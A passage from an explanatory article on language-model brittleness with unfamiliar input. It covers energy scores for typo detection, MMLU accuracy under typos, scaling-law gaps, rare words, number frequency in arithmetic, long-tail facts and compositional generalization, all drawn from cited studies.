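energy = squared error / s + Σ strength × log((1 − p) / p)

Here s is the median squared error on the training text, and p is the share of training examples in which a feature is active. Rare features raise the score more. The logarithm is 2.2 for a feature active in 10 percent of examples and 4.6 for one active in 1 percent. If p is 10 percent for C and 1 percent for A, and s is 0.5, the energy in the example rises from 11.0 for the clean activation to 17.6 for the altered one.

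In the real model, the average energy was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words contained typos. The table gives AUCs for how well the score and two older measures distinguished clean text from text with typos. The older measures are entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average, adjusted for how activations normally vary.

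| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The comparison omits perplexity, the obvious alternative. A model trained on text without typos should assign them very low probability, so its loss on the text might detect typos just as well without an autoencoder.

The energy score also depends on style. It averaged 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, both above the average for clean stories. Shakespeare also scored higher than stories with typos in half their words. The score is therefore a general measure of unfamiliarity, and a high score is not enough to tell whether the model has misunderstood anything.

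Energy does help identify useful training examples. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelled stories by energy and trained copies of the model on different groups. On other misspelled text, the copies trained on stories above the 70th percentile had a loss more than 3 percent lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, but its gains were very small, probably because it had already seen many typos.

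### Whether the extra features cause errors

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU questions. With typos in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 percent for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3 to 86.5 percent for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. In most cases, the written reasoning of GPT-5-thinking-nano suggested that it had detected the typos.

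The first few typos lowered scores by a surprising amount. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5 percent of the words had typos, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75 percent. One explanation is that models had memorized some of the questions, which are common in web text, and a single typo was enough to keep a question from matching the memorized version. Results on a version of MMLU designed to avoid leaked questions fit this explanation. With typos in 75 percent of the words, Llama lost 7.4 points on that version, less than half of what it lost on the original MMLU with typos in 5 percent.

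Llama also activated up to 10 percent more features on this version as typos increased. This does not show that the extra features cause the errors, because typos could raise the number of active features and lower accuracy separately.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Suresh and colleagues compared written passages with versions that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. They shifted Llama's features for the faulty transcripts towards the average for clean text. The share of questions it answered with exactly the right words rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent on the transcripts. They say this nearly closes the gap with the unadjusted model's score of 60.0 percent on clean text.

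However, the adjustment also raised the score on clean text, to 67.9 percent, so the gap between clean and faulty passages shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. If the extra features had been the main cause of errors on noisy text, bringing them back towards normal should have helped the faulty transcripts much more than the clean passages.

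## Whether more data and larger models close the gap

Training a model on more text or giving it more parameters usually lowers its average loss. Whether this also makes the model less brittle depends on where the improvement comes from.

More text helps partly because a larger corpus contains more word sequences, which leaves fewer inputs unseen. It also repeats rare words more often, so a word that occurred 4 times in the smaller corpus might occur 40 times in the larger one. Both effects make unfamiliar input familiar without requiring the model to handle unfamiliar input any better. More text improves generalization only if the model does better on inputs that are still unseen, or on words that are still as rare as before.

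A model's overall score can rise because a larger corpus made more of the test questions familiar or because the model got better at unfamiliar ones, and the score alone can't separate the two. Suppose a test has 600 familiar questions and 400 unfamiliar ones, and a model answers 90 percent of the familiar ones and 50 percent of the unfamiliar ones correctly, for a total of 740. If a larger corpus makes 200 of the unfamiliar questions familiar and accuracy on each kind stays the same, the total rises to 820. The total would also rise to 820 if all 400 questions stayed unfamiliar and accuracy on them rose to 70 percent.

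Researchers can separate the effect of generalization from that of repetition by comparing items with the same count, such as words that occur four times in a small corpus and words that occur four times in a large one. Algayres and colleagues made this comparison and found that the networks trained on more text did better, though the test sentences differed between the two corpora. Comparing model sizes is simpler, because models that share a training text were trained on each word the same number of times.

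### Parallel and converging losses

A model can improve on unfamiliar text and still do worse on it than on ordinary text. In the table, loss on ordinary text falls from 3.0 to 2.0, and loss on unfamiliar text starts at 4.0.

| | Before | After, if the losses fall in parallel | After, if they converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar text | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

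With a gap of 1.0, a typical token of unfamiliar text gets about 37 percent as much probability as a typical token of ordinary text. With a gap of 0.4, it gets about 67 percent as much.

Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because unfamiliar text can be harder to predict even for a perfect model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the unavoidable part of a loss irreducible. This part does not depend on the model, so changing the model can change the gap only through the rest of the loss, called the excess loss.

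The difference and the ratio can still lead to different conclusions. If the irreducible losses in the example are 1.5 for ordinary text and 2.0 for unfamiliar text, the excess losses start at 1.5 and 2.0. In the parallel case, they fall to 0.5 and 1.0. The difference is still 0.5, but the excess loss on unfamiliar text goes from a third higher than on ordinary text to twice as high. In the converging case, they fall to 0.5 and 0.4, so by this measure the model is no longer worse on unfamiliar text.

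### Loss on other kinds of text

The first large study of these trends found something close to parallel losses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured loss on held-out WebText2 and on four other sources, including Wikipedia and two collections of books. On WebText2, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

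loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula predicts a loss of about 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and 2.4 for one with a billion. It has no term for irreducible loss, so it predicts that loss will approach zero as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't hold indefinitely.

The paper describes the results on the other sources in three ways that do not quite agree. In one passage, loss on those sources follows a power law with nearly the same exponent as loss on WebText2. If a source's loss were always 10 percent higher than WebText2's, for example, the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.24 as models grew from a million to a billion parameters. The summary describes a roughly constant offset, which would keep the gap at about 0.40, and a figure caption describes an offset that grows very slowly. In all three versions, larger models do better on the other sources,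 but the ratio of their loss there to their loss on WebText2 never falls.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's loss on the other sources depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2. A large model stopped partway through training did about as well on them as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Extra parameters therefore helped on other text only by improving the model's predictions in general. But the other sources were all ordinary English, so the models were tested only on mildly unfamiliar text.

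In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested what determines how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another. They used over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and varied one factor at a time, including the training text, model size, tokenizer and type of network. Only the training text made a large difference. The table shows some of their results for Llama models trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material.

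| Training text | Parameters | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 365 million | 2.98 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 417 million | 2.90 | 3.89 | 0.99 |
| The Pile | 365 million | 3.41 | 2.82 | 0.59 |
| The Pile | 417 million | 3.32 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

The larger models improved by nearly the same amount on both texts, so the gap hardly changed. Training the larger model on the Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu lowered its loss on the Pile from 3.89 to 2.75, so at least 1.14 of the 3.89 was excess loss that a model of the same size could avoid with different training text. By Kaplan and colleagues' power law, achieving the same reduction through size alone would take roughly a hundred times as many parameters, though this is only a guide because the exponent comes from other data.

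Mayilvahanan and colleagues fit the relation between two losses with a curve:

unfamiliar loss = K × (ordinary loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that any model trained on a given text could reach on ordinary and unfamiliar text, and K and κ set the curve's slope and shape. With E₁ = 1, κ = 1, K = 1 and E₂ = 2, the curve gives the parallel case from the earlier example. Changing K to 1.6 and E₂ to 0.8 gives the converging case. The training text determines the curve, and a larger model only moves further along it, so whether size narrows the gap depends on which text the developer chose.

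E₂ depends on the training text, unlike the irreducible loss of the language. A model trained only on educational web pages may never learn to predict program code well, however large it is, because it has seen so little code. In that case, training on different text could remove much of E₂.

Training text can also affect performance on tasks without affecting average loss on text. Two 417-million-parameter models, one trained on the web collection FineWeb-Edu and the other on the web collection C4, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five text collections. On the correct answers to five sets of test questions, the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. About five sixths of that difference came from MMLU, a set of academic questions. FineWeb-Edu's educational text should help with these questions, but leaked copies of them may explain part of the advantage.

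The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on training text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues judged the effect of size from plots, without fitting separate curves, and the models they trained from scratch were small. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently.

### Rare words within familiar text

As models grow, their loss on rare words in ordinary text gets closer to their loss on common words. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, measured the surprisal of every word in four English collections, among them newspaper editorials and an Agatha Christie novel. They divided the words into five equal groups by frequency in the Pile and compared models of different sizes from four families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Larger models had lower surprisal than smaller ones, and the difference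 was greatest for the rarest fifth of the words.

They also followed the Pythia models through training, which processed about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Training step | Tokens processed | What the models had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 billion | Mainly to predict frequent tokens |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | To predict rarer tokens as well, with little difference between sizes |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | Larger models had begun to pull ahead |
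| 143,000 | 300 billion | Larger models were ahead by most on the rarest words |

Rare words appear more times as training continues, so improvement over time reflects both repetition and generalization. Comparing model sizes avoids this problem because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. At any step, the largest and smallest models had encountered a given word the same number of times, but the largest had learned more from those encounters.

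Part of the larger models' advantage came from using words much earlier in the text. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the preceding 49, 24 or 9 tokens, surprisal on the rarest words rose more for the larger models. A rare surname is easy to predict if it appeared a page earlier and the model can still see it, so some of the improvement may come from better use of context rather than more knowledge of the word. Memorization may also contribute, because the text of the Christie novel, published in 1920, is freely available online. It is less likely to explain the whole result, because the pattern was similar in all four collections.

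Oh and colleagues were mainly interested in how well surprisal predicts reading times. People slow down at rare words, but larger models predict these words better than readers do, so their surprisal is too low to account for the delay. This poorer fit to human reading does not mean that larger models are worse at predicting text.

The convergence for rare words is compatible with the parallel losses for other kinds of text. A larger model can learn more from each occurrence of a rare word in the training text, but it has few examples of the other kinds of text to learn from. Rare words also start with a high loss, which probably leaves more room for improvement.

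A model with lower loss on rare words is not necessarily more robust by other measures. In White and Arase's study, the drop in grammatical accuracy on rare words was not consistently smaller in larger models. The performance of Haller and colleagues' truth probes declined most steeply in the largest model, perhaps because of the choice of layers. Model size did matter for learning the meaning of "let alone".

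### Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models calculate more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text. They used models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. For each task, they counted how often the numbers occur in the Pile, then subtracted accuracy on the least frequent tenth of numbers from accuracy on the most frequent tenth. The table shows this frequency gap for the largest model, GPT-J, with 2 or 16 solved examples in the prompt. For the unit conversions, they counted how often the number appears near the unit word.

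| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Frequency gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Frequency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Add | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 88.6% | 16.4 points |
| Convert hours to minutes | 19.4% | 58.0 points | 42.8% | 80.1 points |
| Convert years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points | 56.7% | 58.7 points |
| Convert decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 100% | 0 points |

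Even the least frequent numbers in the multiplication test occur millions of times in the Pile, so a lack of exposure to the numbers themselves can't explain the errors. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, as multiples of ten are. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher on 24, which has many small factors, than on 23, which is prime. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding factors are possible and do not claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy.

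The two smaller models had smaller frequency gaps than GPT-J, but this doesn't make them more robust. They solved few problems except those with the most common numbers. As models improve, the gap can first grow and then shrink. Invented scores show how:

| Model | Common numbers | Uncommon numbers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Large | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

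A growing gap can therefore be an intermediate stage that later disappears, as it did for converting decades to years. A remaining bias can also go unnoticed when accuracy is near perfect, as it did for o1 until McCoy and colleagues made the problems harder. A fair test of whether scale has removed the effect should use problems hard enough that the model still makes mistakes.

### Facts that few documents mention

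No rule connects individual facts the way rules connect arithmetic problems, so a model trained on the birthplaces of a thousand poets cannot use them to work out the birthplace of another.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on factual questions depends on the number of relevant training documents. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. When they checked 300 of these documents by hand, about 60 percent contained at least some useful information, and 33 percent contained enough to answer the question.

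BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and over 55 percent when it contained around 10,000. Annotators given the relevant passages did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so these questions are not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer more accurately. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all documents relevant to those questions (about 30 percent of the training corpus), and trained a second 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on those with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

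BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents about a fact grew a thousandfold, or 10 points for every factor of ten. If a corpus five times as large contained five times as many documents about every fact, accuracy would rise by roughly 7 points. This gain would come from repetition, with no improvement in generalization. Kandpal and colleagues also doubt that more varied sources would help much, because facts that are rare in one source tend to be rare in others. Across five corpora, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

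Larger models answered more accurately when the number of relevant training documents was the same, so they learned more from the same exposure. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and concluded that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong specialized system. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example, a thousand times fewer. They mention that the required size varies between models and datasets, which may explain the difference, but the difference also shows how imprecise the forecast is.

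The forecast also assumes that developers increase only the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues note that the largest models of the time had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, only a few per parameter for a model of BLOOM's size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 20 per parameter, following a later rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. By that rule, a model of BLOOM's size should train on about 3.5 trillion tokens. A line fitted to models trained on too little data probably underestimates what a better-trained model of the same size could learn. The line fits the model sizes that Kandpal and colleagues tested well, with an R² of 0.98, but this cannot validate extending it to models millions of times larger.

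Looking up a fact takes fewer resources than adding training data or enlarging the model. Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs, found by a keyword search, to each prompt. This improved accuracy however many relevant documents the training data contained, and it helped most on questions with few. When they supplied the correct paragraph instead, the models did best on the rarest facts, as people had. The models could therefore use information about obscure subjects that they had not stored.

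### New combinations at larger scale

Combinations of known parts are a better test of generalization, because a learner can work out what an unseen combination means. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested whether scale is enough for an ordinary network to do this. They trained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of a transformer, to imitate the outputs of other small networks. Each target network was a weighted sum of a few fixed sets of parameters, called modules. The learner received a number sequence as input, along with a description of the modules in use.

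There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, and 4,960 ways to choose 3 out of 32, before counting different weights. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on some combinations and tested them on others. The networks did better on new combinations when they had trained on more combinations and, given enough data, when they were larger. The number of training combinations a network needed grew more slowly than the total number available. With 16 modules and up to 3 at a time, large enough networks predicted the outputs for new combinations with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This held whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence or a set of examples.

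Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, far fewer than it would need to memorize each combination separately. Their experiments show that training can find such a compact solution in this setting.

Networks succeeded only when every module occurred in training and the modules were linked. If modules A to H occur only with one another, and modules I to P only with one another, the training data contains no evidence of how A combines with I. The failure on "jump twice" in SCAN looks like a related problem, and adding more commands with other verbs would not have linked "jump" to "twice".

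The conditions are easy to check in an artificial task but not in language, where no one has a complete list of the modules. Redhardt and colleagues also generated new inputs throughout training, so their networks never ran out of examples of the combinations they were learning. Ordinary text contains many examples of some combinations but only one or two of others.

*COGITAO* (2025) tested transformers on visual puzzles that required new combinations of known operations, and found that increasing the models' size from 1 million to 25 million parameters brought no noticeable improvement. The models all trained on 100,000 examples, which may have been too few, since Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps when there is enough data. The puzzles may also be harder to learn than sums of modules.

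*-CFQ* varied the amount of training data on questions like those in CFQ and found that more data kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that varied the size of pretrained models translating sentences into formal representations of their meaning. When the models were trained further on the task, larger ones did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When the models were given examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but still not as well as smaller models with further training.

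None of these results gives a rate at which the gap closes for language in general. Redhardt and colleagues' results show that ordinary networks can generalize to new combinations, but the other studies are good evidence that adding parameters does not reliably produce this ability.

### Why an endless supply of new sentences does not settle the question

LeBrun and colleagues expect the chance of meeting a new sentence to stay above zero even for samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the data available for training. They are almost certainly right, but the common conclusion that errors must therefore persist at any scale does not follow.

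The error rate depends on how many inputs are new and on how often the model fails on each kind of input:

error rate = share new × error rate on new inputs + share seen × error rate on seen inputs

In the documents written after the Pile, 98 percent of ten-token sequences were new. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of new sequences and 1 percent of seen ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 9.8 percent. If better training lowers the error rate on new sequences to 1 percent, the overall rate also falls to 1 percent, although 98 percent of the sequences are still new.

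LeBrun and colleagues give two sentences that had probably never appeared in print before their paper: "The East pond in Parc Lafontaine was filled to the brim with Diet Coke" and "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized". Anyone can tell that the first is far more probable, and a model can too if it has learned about ponds, drinks and English grammar from other sentences. Addition is an even clearer example of handling unseen inputs, since a short program gives the right answer to infinitely many sums that no one has ever written down.

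LeBrun and colleagues found that their networks still underestimated the probability of rare sentences when trained on more data. They learned this by measuring the networks' errors, and could not have inferred it from the sentences' novelty alone.

The argument is stronger for information that a model cannot infer from anything else, such as a poet's birthplace or whether a rare verb has a passive. The training text will always omit some of these facts, and a model without access to other sources will not know them. But even the best possible learner would not know them from the same text, so a wrong answer about such a fact is a gap in knowledge, not evidence of brittleness.
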